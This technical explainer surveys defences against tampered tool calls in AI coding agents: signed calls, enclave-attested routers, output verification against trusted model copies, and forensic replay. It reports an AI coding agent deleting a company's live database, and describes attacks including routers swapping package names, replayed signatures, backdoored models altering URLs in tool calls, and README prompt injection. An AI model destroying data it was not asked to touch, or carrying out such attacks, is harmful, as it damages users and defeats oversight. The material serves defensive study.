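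Limits on access can't prevent harm that an agent does with the access it needs. A coding agent must be able to edit the program it is repairing. When Luo and colleagues' router changed one line of Django's text-escaping code, the edit used a permitted tool on a permitted file and needed no network access. A sandbox would have protected the developer's computer but let the flawed line into the program, where it could harm users. To stop such a change before release, someone has to recognise the flaw or find out that the model didn't write the line.

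## Signed tool calls

A digital signature from the host would have exposed the change to Django's text-escaping code, because a signature made over the model's original line wouldn't match the altered line.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and with a modern function nobody can find other data that produces it. A host that signs its tool calls also creates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The host computes a signature from the data and the private key, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. According to AWS's *Verify*, a successful check means that an authorised user of the key signed the message and that the message hasn't changed since.

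A router can still read and forward a signed call, but it can't sign a different one without the private key. Signing doesn't interfere with routing, whereas encrypting the whole message would.

### How sign-c works

Luo and colleagues, whose router altered the Django line, proposed a defence called sign-c in the same May 2026 paper. It puts a signing gateway at the host and a small program, called a shim, on the developer's computer. The agent sends its requests to the shim, which passes them to the router, so neither the agent nor the model's API has to change.

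For each response, the gateway signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn within it, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that the agent executes, and *H* is the hash function. The function κ puts data into a standard form. For a response, it keeps only the finish reason and the ordered tool calls, each with its identifier, name and arguments.

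The shim receives a call *c*′, which may or may not be the original, and has its own copy of the request, *q*′. It passes the call to the agent only if

Vrfy<sub>*pk*</sub>(*b*, σ) = 1 and *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*′)), *H*(κ(*c*′))⟩

where σ is the signature and *pk* is the host's public key. The signature check establishes that the host signed *b*, and the comparison establishes that *b* describes this call, in answer to this request, on this turn. Without the session and turn, a router could save a genuine signed call to delete a build folder and deliver it again the next day. Without the request, it could ask the host a question of its own and pass off the signed answer as a reply to the developer.

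Suppose the host signs the call

`{"name": "run", "arguments": {"command": "npm install lodash"}}`

and the router's software returns it with the fields in another order:

`{"arguments": {"command": "npm install lodash"}, "name": "run"}`

Both versions have the same standard form and therefore the same hash, so the shim accepts the call. If the router replaces "lodash" with another package, the hash changes and the shim discards the call before the agent sees it.

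| What the router does | What the shim receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders fields or changes spacing | The same standard form | Accepted |
| Rewrites the explanation around the call | The same standard form, which omits the text | Accepted |
| Changes the package name | A call with a different hash | Rejected |
| Adds a second call | A list of calls with a different hash | Rejected |
| Resends yesterday's signed call | A signature for another session or turn | Rejected |
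| Removes the signature | An unsigned call | Rejected, if the shim expects a signature |

Rewriting the explanation is harmless only if the agent doesn't run commands from it. An agent that runs fenced code blocks in the explanation, as gptme does by default, would need κ to cover the explanation too.

Luo and colleagues describe κ in terms of tool calls and finish reasons, but don't list which parts of a request it keeps. A router can also cause a harmful call by adding instructions to the user's message, and if κ dropped the message, the host would sign the resulting call and the shim would accept it. An optional encryption layer in sign-c protects the message but leaves the model's name readable for routing. The paper says that sending a request to another model would cause a key mismatch, but also that a provider needs only one key pair. If a provider used one key for all its models,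 a router could switch the request to a cheaper one without being detected, unless the signed request included the model's name. An implementation should therefore hash the messages, tool definitions and model name as well as the calls.

### Standard form or exact bytes

Honest routers routinely change responses, so signing the whole response, though it looks simpler, can cause false alarms. LiteLLM's *v1.63.0* release notes record a typical case. When the gateway passed on Claude's reasoning, it used the field name `signature_delta` instead of Anthropic's `signature`, which the release corrected. A signature over the exact bytes of such a response would have failed for every customer, although nobody had tampered with it.

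Luo and colleagues measured this on 439 pairs of original and altered programming answers by varying how much of the response the host signed. When the signature covered the text as well as the tool calls, the shim rejected every reformatted response. When it covered the raw bytes, the shim rejected a response even if only a single field had moved. When it left out the executed part, the shim detected no tampering.

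Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, takes the opposite view. Under this draft standard, the host signs the exact bytes it serves, after removing any compression. Flores argues that if each program extracts the important parts of a response, two programs may get different results when checking the same valid signature. Tool calls do carry this risk, because if a shim and an agent parse a response differently, the shim could approve one command and the agent could run another. But signing exact bytes works only on a direct connection or through a router that forwards responses unchanged. An agent behind a router that converts formats needs a standard form, and it would be safest for the shim to give the agent the standardised call it has just checked.

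### Pinning the key in advance

A router could remove the signature and forward the response as if the host had never signed it. To prevent this, the shim pins the host's public key, meaning it stores the key in advance and treats any unsigned response from that host as a failure. The router can then block signed calls only by not forwarding them, which the developer will notice.

The key has to reach the shim by a path the router doesn't control. If the developer can connect to the host's own domain, the shim can fetch the key there. Otherwise, Luo and colleagues suggest including the key in the shim's signed installer, much as browsers come with a list of websites that require encryption. This fails if the router's operator also supplies the client software, since the operator could put its own key in the installer.

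Flores adds that the shim must look up the key under the name of the provider the customer meant to use, never under a name in the response. Otherwise, a router could sign an altered call with its own key and name itself in the response, and the signature would verify. In Flores's design, a host also publishes a statement in the domain name system that it signs everything. If the client can't look up that statement, it uses the policy in a separately signed register, so an attacker can't remove the signing requirement by blocking the lookup.

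### Results for sign-c

The shim rejected every altered response that Luo and colleagues sent it, including 353 from the APPS programming exercises and 58 from Django. On AgentDojo, sign-c reduced the router's attack success rate with Claude Opus 4.6 from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of its users' tasks, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack. Discarding an altered call doesn't recover the original, which may explain some of the difference.

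The shim wrongly rejected none of 694 unaltered AgentDojo responses. If those responses were independent, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that makes 30 requests per task would have an unaltered response rejected in about one task in eight.

sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. The percentage is so low partly because the model was slow. For a model that answers in half a second, the same delay would be about 0.6%, which is still negligible.

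The tests of honest reformatting covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, not reassembled streams or conversion between providers' formats. Conversion could well cause trouble because sign-c signs the finish reason. If the host signs "tool_use" and a router that standardises finish reasons, as OpenRouter does, delivers "tool_calls", the shim will reject an honest response unless κ treats the two as equal. The researchers signed responses with their own gateway, so the results don't show how the scheme would perform inside a large provider's systems.

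### Streams and declared changes in AEX

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a similar extension that covers more of the response. The host adds an `attestation` field containing a hash of the request, a hash of the output and a signature. AEX puts the whole response into a standard form, so field order and spacing don't matter, and the signature protects the text as well as the tool calls. The client chooses which parts of its request the hash must cover. The client can also have the hash record that a field was absent, which prevents a router from adding a setting such as `tool_choice` unnoticed.

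Streaming complicates signing because the host sends the start of the response before the model has finished the call. Luo and colleagues suggest that providers put the signature in a response header, but a server sends the header first, when there is no complete call to sign. AEX puts the signature in the last piece of the stream. Leaving out some fixed labels, it computes

chain<sub>0</sub> = *H*(*r* ‖ *e*)

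chain<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(chain<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *H*(*i* ‖ *C*<sub>*i*</sub>))

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data, *r* is the hash of the client's request, *e* is the hash of the request the host actually ran, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*th piece of the stream. The host signs the last value in the chain. Changing, removing or reordering any piece changes that value, and a stream that stops early has no final signature. The agent has to wait for the signature before it runs anything.

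A router that only regroups the pieces also breaks the chain, so AEX lets trusted intermediaries declare their changes. For example, a gateway that joins a stream into a single response signs a receipt with the hashes from before and after the change and a label for what it did. The receipts must link the host's original output to the delivered one without a gap.

The customer doesn't have to see the intermediate versions, and AEX doesn't check whether a declared change was reasonable. A trusted router could replace lodash with another package, sign a receipt for the change, and pass verification. The customer would have proof of which company changed the response, but only after the agent had run the command. Customers who don't trust a router should refuse any declared change to a tool call. Signing the calls separately, as sign-c does, would let them enforce that refusal while the router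 reformats the rest of the response.

To stop a router from reusing an old response, AEX lets the client send a random number, called a nonce, which the host includes in what it signs. Flores requires clients that verify responses to send a nonce and to choose it themselves, because they couldn't tell an old nonce from a new one if the host chose it. A retry also needs a new nonce, because the model may answer the same request with a different call.

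Guan tested AEX on one computer with a simulated host and no real model, network or commercial router. All 100 measured runs passed verification, with a median checking time of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds depending on the scenario.

### Logs as evidence

An agent's log records the call that arrived, which the router may already have altered. A customer who also saves the host's signature can later show what the host signed without the host's cooperation. But logging helps with later investigation, as Help Net Security notes. If the agent runs a call without checking its signature, finding the mismatch afterward won't undo any installation the call performed.

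A log is more convincing if its owner can't rewrite it undetected. In an append-only log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so editing or deleting an entry changes every later hash. The owner could still rebuild the whole chain, so someone else needs to hold a recent hash to detect this. One draft posted with the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, gives each signer such a chain and allows proofs from a public log and signatures from outside witnesses.

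Flores leaves public logs to future work but explains why signatures need them. A host can declare its key stolen, which invalidates every signature made with that key, and a customer can't tell a real theft from a false claim. Flores advises customers to save the result of each check and the list of keys that were valid at the time.

Publishing hashes instead of full responses protects privacy only partly. Anyone can hash a predictable command such as `npm install lodash` and look for a match in the log. Including a secret random value in each hash would prevent this.

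### What a signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key vouched for the call, but the host may have run different weights from the ones it names. Flores acknowledges that a provider can validly sign a false model name, though the customer then has lasting proof of the false claim.

LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* describes a gateway that signs each call it sends to a tool server, so the server can reject calls that bypassed the gateway. The signature would still be valid if the gateway itself had altered the call. Similarly, an intruder who controls a host's signing system could sign any command.

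A signature also doesn't make a call safe. The host signs calls that result from prompt injection too, so the agent still needs its sandbox and permission checks. Nor does a signature show which program and weights the host ran, so evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as a hardware enclave.

### Who signs tool calls today

As of late 2026, no major model developer appears to sign the tool calls it returns. In March, Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) reported that OpenAI doesn't sign its API responses and that Anthropic signs the blocks containing Claude's reasoning but not its text or tool calls. In August, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses, but at least two smaller hosts do. Phala issues signed receipts, and EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every response from its EigenAI service. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, signs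 something narrower, described in its *Verify Request Signature*.

As Wu and colleagues point out, the protection depends on what the signature covers and whose signatures the client trusts.

| Signer | What the signature covers | Would it expose a changed package name? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning blocks | No |
| Moonshot AI | The client's nonce, the time and the model's name | No |
| EigenLabs | The model's name and the text of the prompt and response | Apparently not, if the call is in its own field |
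| Phala | Hashes of the exact request and response | Yes, if the client checks |

Moonshot presents its signature partly as a way to check that a proxy hasn't substituted another model. The signature proves only that Moonshot accepted a request with a particular nonce and model name. A router could send Moonshot a trivial request with the customer's nonce, collect the signature, and answer the real request with a cheaper model. The customer also has to ask Moonshot whether a signature is valid, and must do so directly rather than through the router.

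EigenLabs states that a successful check proves that the model, prompt and output are authentic, which is more than a signature can prove. The signed message also has no nonce or timestamp, so an old response to the same prompt would still verify. Phala's receipts do cover tool calls and are signed with a key tied to a hardware enclave. But ordinary clients don't check the receipts, so developers must install a special verifier or proxy.

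Selling one model through several clouds makes signing harder. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), a January incident report, describes requests that failed because of invalid signatures on reasoning blocks. As a workaround, Anthropic told customers not to mix traffic between its own API and the Amazon and Google platforms that also offer Claude. Signed tool calls would have the same problem whenever a router moved a conversation between platforms, unless the platforms shared keys or clients pinned a key for each platform.

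There is also no agreed format. Competing proposals include sign-c, AEX, Flores's draft, and the IETF drafts *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) and *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026). Individuals can post such drafts without the IETF's endorsement. *AFiR SPICE Profile* says that its signed tool calls have been in production since June, but this is self-reported.

Hosts may also have little reason to sign tool calls. They would do the work, but much of the benefit would go to people who reach them through other companies' routers, and customers could use the signatures as evidence against the host in a dispute. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that defences must suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, and bring an immediate benefit at each stage of adoption. sign-c partly meets this condition, because a provider can start alone with one key pair, and its customers are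 protected as soon as they install the shim.

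## Proof of what the router and the host ran

A signature shows who signed a tool call, but not which program handled it. Hardware that supports enclaves can provide evidence of which program did. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The machine's owner can stop the enclave or cut off its network connection, but can't read its memory or change the program inside.

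### How an enclave identifies itself

A customer on another computer can't see what is in the enclave, so isolation alone doesn't help them. Xie and colleagues describe how the customer can check it remotely. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash, known as the measurement, of the exact program it loads. It then issues an attestation, a report that contains the measurement and a signature traceable to the platform's vendor. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

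The report could still be about a different machine from the one the customer is talking to. A router's operator could run the right program in an enclave, collect its report, and send the customer's traffic to an ordinary server. To rule this out, the customer sends a fresh nonce, and the enclave puts it in the report along with a hash of the certificate for its encrypted connection. The customer accepts the connection only if

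*m* = *m*<sup>\*</sup>, *n* = *n*<sup>\*</sup> and *h* = *H*(cert)

where *m*, *n* and *h* are the measurement, nonce and certificate hash in the report, *m*<sup>\*</sup> is the expected measurement, *n*<sup>\*</sup> is the nonce the customer sent, and cert is the certificate of the live connection. An old report has the wrong nonce. A report from another machine has the wrong certificate hash.

The encryption also has to end inside the enclave. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes services that meet this condition from those where a gateway decrypts the connection first. If a gateway does, the customer needs a second, inner layer of encryption that only the enclave can remove. Otherwise, the gateway could still replace `npm install lodash`, even though the enclave behind it is genuine.

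Attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is safe. A router program written to swap package names would still have a valid measurement. The measurement becomes useful once someone has read the source code and rebuilt it to get the same hash, which is much easier for a short program.

### AEGIS: only the relay in an enclave

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues presented AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read or change the traffic. It is unrelated to the firewall of the same name. They modified a popular open-source router so that only the code carrying requests and responses runs in an enclave. Login, choice of account and billing stay on the operator's ordinary server. The enclave and the server exchange eighteen fields, none of which can contain a network address or any text from the conversation. The addresses of the permitted providers are part of the measured program,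 so the operator can choose among them but can't send a request anywhere else.

A small program on the developer's computer checks the enclave before sending anything, so the operator never receives the prompt if the check fails. The verified connection also protects each piece of a streamed response as it arrives, so, unlike with AEX, the agent needn't wait for a signature at the end of the stream.

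AEGIS has 851 lines of code to audit. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines and the most similar open-source enclave gateway has 10,434, because that gateway also converts requests between formats. AEGIS stays short by forwarding everything unchanged, so its customers lose the conversion that makes many routers convenient. The operator publishes each release in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a different program from everyone else.

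In tests, four attacks worked on an ordinary router but failed on AEGIS: rewriting a tool call, swapping a package name, rewriting only under certain conditions, and searching the traffic for secrets. This was expected from the design, because the operator has only encrypted text and so has no readable text to edit. Traffic captured on the operator's side during a live response also contained no readable text. Attempts to redirect a request or name an unlisted provider failed too.

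For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds of delay. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for 2 milliseconds of the delay. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, such as one with large images. All 100 requests to each of three real services succeeded.

In a small pilot, the researchers planted ten flaws in the relay and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. One of the flaws Codex missed let the operator control the model named in the request, as a dishonest reseller would want to. Ten flaws are too few to compare the agents, and a malicious author might hide a flaw better than the researchers did. A developer who repeats the audit should keep the auditing agent's own model traffic off the router under audit.

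The operator can still delay or drop requests and see the size and timing of each encrypted piece. Xie and colleagues cite work in which researchers reconstructed text from such patterns. Padding each piece inside the enclave would hide the sizes, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

### An attested record of the route

The list of providers in AEGIS is part of the program, so changing it means a new measurement and another check by the customer. The gateway designed by Wang and Tian keeps the routing rules separate from the program. With each request, the customer sends the enclave a contract

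*C* = (*R*<sub>0</sub>, *R*, *F*, *k*, *h*)

*R* lists the permitted routes, each with a provider, model, account and address, and *R*<sub>0</sub> lists those the gateway may try first. *F* defines which failures allow a switch from one route to another, *k* limits the number of attempts, and *h* is the hash of an agreed price list. The operator has a policy in the same form, and the enclave allows only what both policies permit, so the operator can narrow the customer's choices but can't add to them.

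When the response ends, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the tokens used, the charge and a hash of the response. The customer's software checks the record against the contract. In one test, the researchers removed a failed first attempt from the record, as a gateway might do to hide a fallback, and the software rejected the altered record. Because the record arrives after the response, an agent should wait for it before running a tool call.

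| Question | AEGIS | Wang and Tian's gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator change a tool call unnoticed? | No | No, if the agent waits for the record |
| Who chooses the provider? | The operator, from a list in the measured program | The enclave, within the limits set by customer and operator |
| Does the customer get a signed record of the route? | No | Yes |
| Does it show which model the host ran? | No | No |

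The added flexibility gives an auditor more code to read, because the enclave interprets contracts and builds a separate request for each provider. In tests without an enclave, the gateway added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, and its peak throughput was 78.9% of an ordinary gateway's. A prototype in an Amazon enclave completed 30 live requests, each with only one permitted route. Fallback has been tested only against simulated providers.

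Neither design protects against a hostile host. If the host returns a malicious installation command, both systems will deliver it intact. Xie and colleagues assume an honest host, and Wang and Tian treat a compromised one as out of scope. Wang and Tian also note that their proof doesn't establish whether the host ran the model named in the request. Their record for "gpt-5.5" shows only that the enclave sent a request for that model to a verified address and received a particular answer. The record also bases the charge on the provider's own token count.

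The same limit applies if the "provider" is another router. OpenRouter was one of the three services in the AEGIS tests, and an enclave in front of it protects the path only as far as OpenRouter. Xie and colleagues suggest that each router could verify the next one's enclave, but their prototype does not do this.

### Running the model in an enclave

A host can put its entire serving program, including the model, in an enclave. Large models need GPUs, so the isolation has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor isolates a whole virtual machine and NVIDIA's hardware extends the protection to the GPUs and the links between them. The processor and the GPU each produce a report. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which the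 program in the enclave checks the GPU's report and won't start vLLM unless the report is valid, so customers only need to verify the program.

The weights are usually downloaded separately, so the measurement of the program doesn't cover them. The same design therefore puts hashes of the expected weights, tokenizer and configuration in the measured program, which loads only files that match. For an open-weight model, customers can compare these hashes with those of the published files. The system prompt matters too, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) links each output to the system prompt, the weights and the input in a signed statement. For tool calls, the evidence also has to cover the chat template and parser.

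Closed weights have no public hash to compare. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that an auditor test the hidden weights inside an enclave and certify their hash together with a result, such as a score for resisting prompt injection. A customer could then confirm that the endpoint runs the weights the auditor tested, without seeing them.

The overhead depends mostly on the software. The table includes tests by Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, and one by Cai and colleagues.

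| Setup | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B on one H100, one request at a time | 15% | Cai and colleagues |
| The same, 64 requests at once | 3% | Cai and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 with standard serving software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 with patched software | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |

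The standard software normally schedules the next step while the GPU is still working, but in protected mode it is slower because it has to wait for each token to come back from the GPU first. Encryption also adds about 12 microseconds to each command sent to the GPU. Patching the software and bundling the commands removes nearly all of the slowdown. What remains is too small to be a good reason for a host to refuse attestation.

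Few customers can use attested inference yet, however. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer it through their model APIs, but rated it feasible in the near term because the hardware is ready. Microsoft is further along. Its Azure cloud has a service that publishes the approved versions of the model, serving program and system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that GPU attestation doesn't cover other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

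A hostile host may also own the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets from an enclave through a device installed between the computer's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, so a full fix requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that uses software alone to recover the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with such keys could sign a report for a program that never ran in an enclave.

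Attestation is strongest when the party being checked has no physical access to the machine. An AEGIS operator rents the enclave from Amazon and can't open the server, but a small host that owns its GPUs can open its own servers.

### Why honest reruns differ

Anyone with a trusted copy of an open-weight model can check a host without special hardware by rerunning the same request and comparing the outputs. But the outputs can differ even when the host is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

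A GPU adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same request 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different answers.

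A mismatch between two reruns is weak evidence against a host. If the model gave lodash and another library nearly equal probability, two honest servers could return different installation commands.

### Checking outputs against a trusted copy

The checks below avoid part of this problem by not generating a new response. The verifier feeds the host's prompt and response into the trusted copy and examines each token given the host's own earlier tokens, so one rounding difference can't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating text because the model processes all the tokens at once.

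*TOPLOC* (2025) has the host save a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the values and allows small differences. In the paper's tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *DiFR* reports, however, that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses quantization. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model with the help of computers its developers didn't control. Checking responses took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate them. The verifiers could also check a random selection. The computers' owners didn't know which responses would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

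TOPLOC has a serious weakness for tool calls because its fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A hostile host could write its own installation command, pass it through the genuine model and save a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* also introduces a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which has the same weakness. It detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens and takes 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

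Token-DiFR, the other method in that paper, checks the choice of tokens. A model's randomness comes from a random-number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. In the sampling method used by vLLM, the next token is

*t̂* = argmax<sub>*i*</sub> (ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> + *T g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is a random number derived from the seed. A verifier with the seed can work out which token the host should have chosen. If the host returned *t*<sup>\*</sup> instead, the verifier computes

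δ = (ℓ<sub>*t̂*</sub> + *T g*<sub>*t̂*</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>*t*\*</sub> + *T g*<sub>*t*\*</sub>)

Suppose each package name is one token and *T* = 1. The model scores lodash at 10 and a malicious package at 2, and their random numbers are 0.5 and 1.5. Their totals are 10.5 and 3.5, so δ would be 7 if the host returned the malicious package. Rounding normally changes a choice only when the totals are almost equal, so δ is then near zero.

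In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method identified 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. For one Qwen model, the method couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when it had to allow for several types of GPU. The tests averaged scores over many tokens and didn't include tool calls or constrained decoding, so the example describes something the method should be able to do but hasn't been tested on.

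The customer should choose the seed. If the claimed model installs an unneeded package in 2% of attempts, a host free to pick the seed would need about 50 tries, on average, to find one that makes the model produce such a call, and the call would be a genuine output of that model. *Sable* (2026) therefore defines verifiable inference with a seed that the server did not choose. The host must also disclose how it samples. Switching off random sampling avoids the need for a seed, but a dishonest host can then run the real model for requests with that setting and a different model for the rest.

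### Exact reruns

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that a verifier often doesn't have to tolerate rounding differences at all. Ordinary serving software gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the following stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the weights, in the exact format the host uses
- the way the host splits the model across GPUs
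- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

In the tests, the contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the results. Most of this information rarely changes, so a host would mainly have to record the batch size. The main source of variation that such a record would miss was some software for quantized weights, which adds numbers in whatever order they become ready. Because of this software, Kimi K2 Thinking was the only model tested whose results varied for no recorded reason.

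The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In a test of one part of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type.

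Hosts can also make results independent of the batch size. Cankaya cites an early version that reduced throughput by about 20% and a 2026 report in which DeepSeek claims minimal overhead. The host in *EigenAI* (2026) produces repeatable outputs in normal use, and others rerun the computation only if someone disputes a result. This keeps the extra computation low, but a customer who never suspects a tool call won't dispute it.

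Random checks can catch rare misreporting with modest hardware. If a host misreports 0.1% of its records, a verifier who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>) of finding at least one misreported record. By Cankaya's estimates, that many checks a day would take about 30 server processors and no GPUs. If the host committed to its records before the check, it can't behave well only when checked, as it could with a test prompt.

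Random checks deter cheating, but they can't be relied on to stop a particular bad call. If the host answered a million requests that day, the verifier would have about a 0.3% chance of examining any given bad call, and the agent would probably have run the call before the verifier examined it. Checking every call before it runs would require a trusted copy of the model that is always available, and a developer who has one may not need the host.

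### Closed weights

Customers of a closed model can't run a trusted copy, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that they rerun selected parts of the computation inside an enclave that keeps the weights secret. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses no GPU enclaves. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then asks the model's owner to prove how far each response departed from what the claimed model would compute. The results are meaningful only over many requests, so they can expose a dishonest service but not a single altered call.

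A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but generating one takes a lot of computing. Song's system needed about 450 seconds on a GPU to produce one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, though an ordinary processor checked it in 10 milliseconds.

Song's proofs can also miss some cheating, because they check only a random sample of the work. With the default settings, a host could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. A package name is only a few tokens long, so a host could easily swap one, and Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't prevent. Lowering this share to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work and would still allow up to 40 changed tokens in a 400-token response.

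The hidden weights may be deceptive. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to a large model whose weights are mostly zeros or simple filler, so a much smaller model inside it effectively produces the output. The proof is valid because the provider did run the committed weights. An independent test of those weights, as in *Attestable Audit*, could reveal that the model performs worse than advertised.

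With open weights, neither a correct hash nor an exact rerun would reveal a backdoor that someone planted before their release.

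## Finding the source of an unexpected tool call

A developer who finds a strange command in an agent's session usually has no signature or attestation to check, so the only evidence is what the agent saved and how the same services answer new requests. Suppose the developer asked a coding agent that uses a router to fix a failing build, and the agent received a call to install an unfamiliar package instead of lodash.

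An ordinary mistake is a reasonable first guess. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined public reports of agent incidents and found no attacker behind 62 of the 72 that caused real-world harm. These reports probably undercount tampering, because a victim who doesn't suspect the router would report an altered call as the model's mistake.

### Saving the evidence

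The developer should pause the agent before it runs the call or sends another request. If the command has already run, the developer should protect the machine and its credentials before looking for the source.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. For an unexpected tool call, that is the raw response, including the headers and every piece of the stream, exactly as it arrived. A log of the parsed call would not show whether the agent's software had repaired an argument or extracted the call from ordinary text. The developer also needs the request that produced the response and copies of the files the agent had read.

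New tests should start soon after the unexpected call. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers can update a service without telling anyone, which may make the original behaviour impossible to reproduce.

### Reading the call and the conversation

The quickest check is whether the request declared the tool. In this case, the request declared `run`, the tool that was called. A call to an undeclared tool would suggest that the host doesn't constrain the model's output or that someone added the call. It wouldn't prove tampering, because Kimi K2 made such calls on a vLLM server where no one had tampered with the output.

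The next step is to find where the package's name first appears in the saved conversation. If it first appears in a README file or a web page, prompt injection is the most likely cause. If it first appears in one of the model's earlier responses, the developer should investigate that response rather than the tool call, because a router could have altered the response and led the model to make the call. If the name doesn't appear before the call, the model, the host or the router could be the source.

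*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a similar search. A research agent had produced a report with false information, and an analyst suspected the model, some manipulated web pages, or a poisoned document in the agent's collection. The analyst could rule out the model and the web pages from the agent's log, but the log didn't show which document the agent had loaded. That left 1,518 places in the program's code where the bad data might have entered, and checking them by hand would have taken hours. Logging each file name as the program loaded it would have identified the document.

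The developer can also compare the call with the explanation that came with it. If the explanation is "I'll install lodash" and the call installs something else, a router may have changed the call but not the text. But a hostile host could produce the same mismatch. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a backdoored Phi-4 model that changes a URL inside a tool call without affecting the surrounding text. A faulty parser can also cause a mismatch by damaging an argument.

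An explanation that matches the tool call is even weaker evidence that the call came from the model. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the router rewrote some explanations to fit the malicious call. Other altered responses had no explanation, but that is weak evidence of tampering because models often call tools without writing one.

### Replaying the request

Because a model's answers vary, sending the request again once can't establish a cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues test a suspected cause *H* by running an agent many times with it and many times without it, changing nothing else. The effect of *H* on a harmful result *h* is

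τ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

where do(*H*) means that the investigator puts the cause in place, and do(¬*H*) that the investigator removes it. The team applied this to a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. Reports blamed the fact that development work shared that database. In the reconstruction, current models deleted the live data in about half of the sessions with a shared database and in none of the 15 with a separate one.

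Before replaying a request, the developer should remove any live credentials, and the agent must not run tool calls from the replies. If the developer suspects a README, they can replay the request with and without the planted instruction. To test the router, the developer sends the original request many times through the router, directly to the host that the router used, and to a reference endpoint. Requests sent through the router should specify the original host, because OpenRouter may switch hosts in the middle of a session. Alternating between the routes prevents a service update from affecting only one of them.

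| Where the unfamiliar package recurs | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On all three routes | Something in the request, such as planted instructions, or a habit of the model | An earlier response altered by the router, or a backdoor in the published weights |
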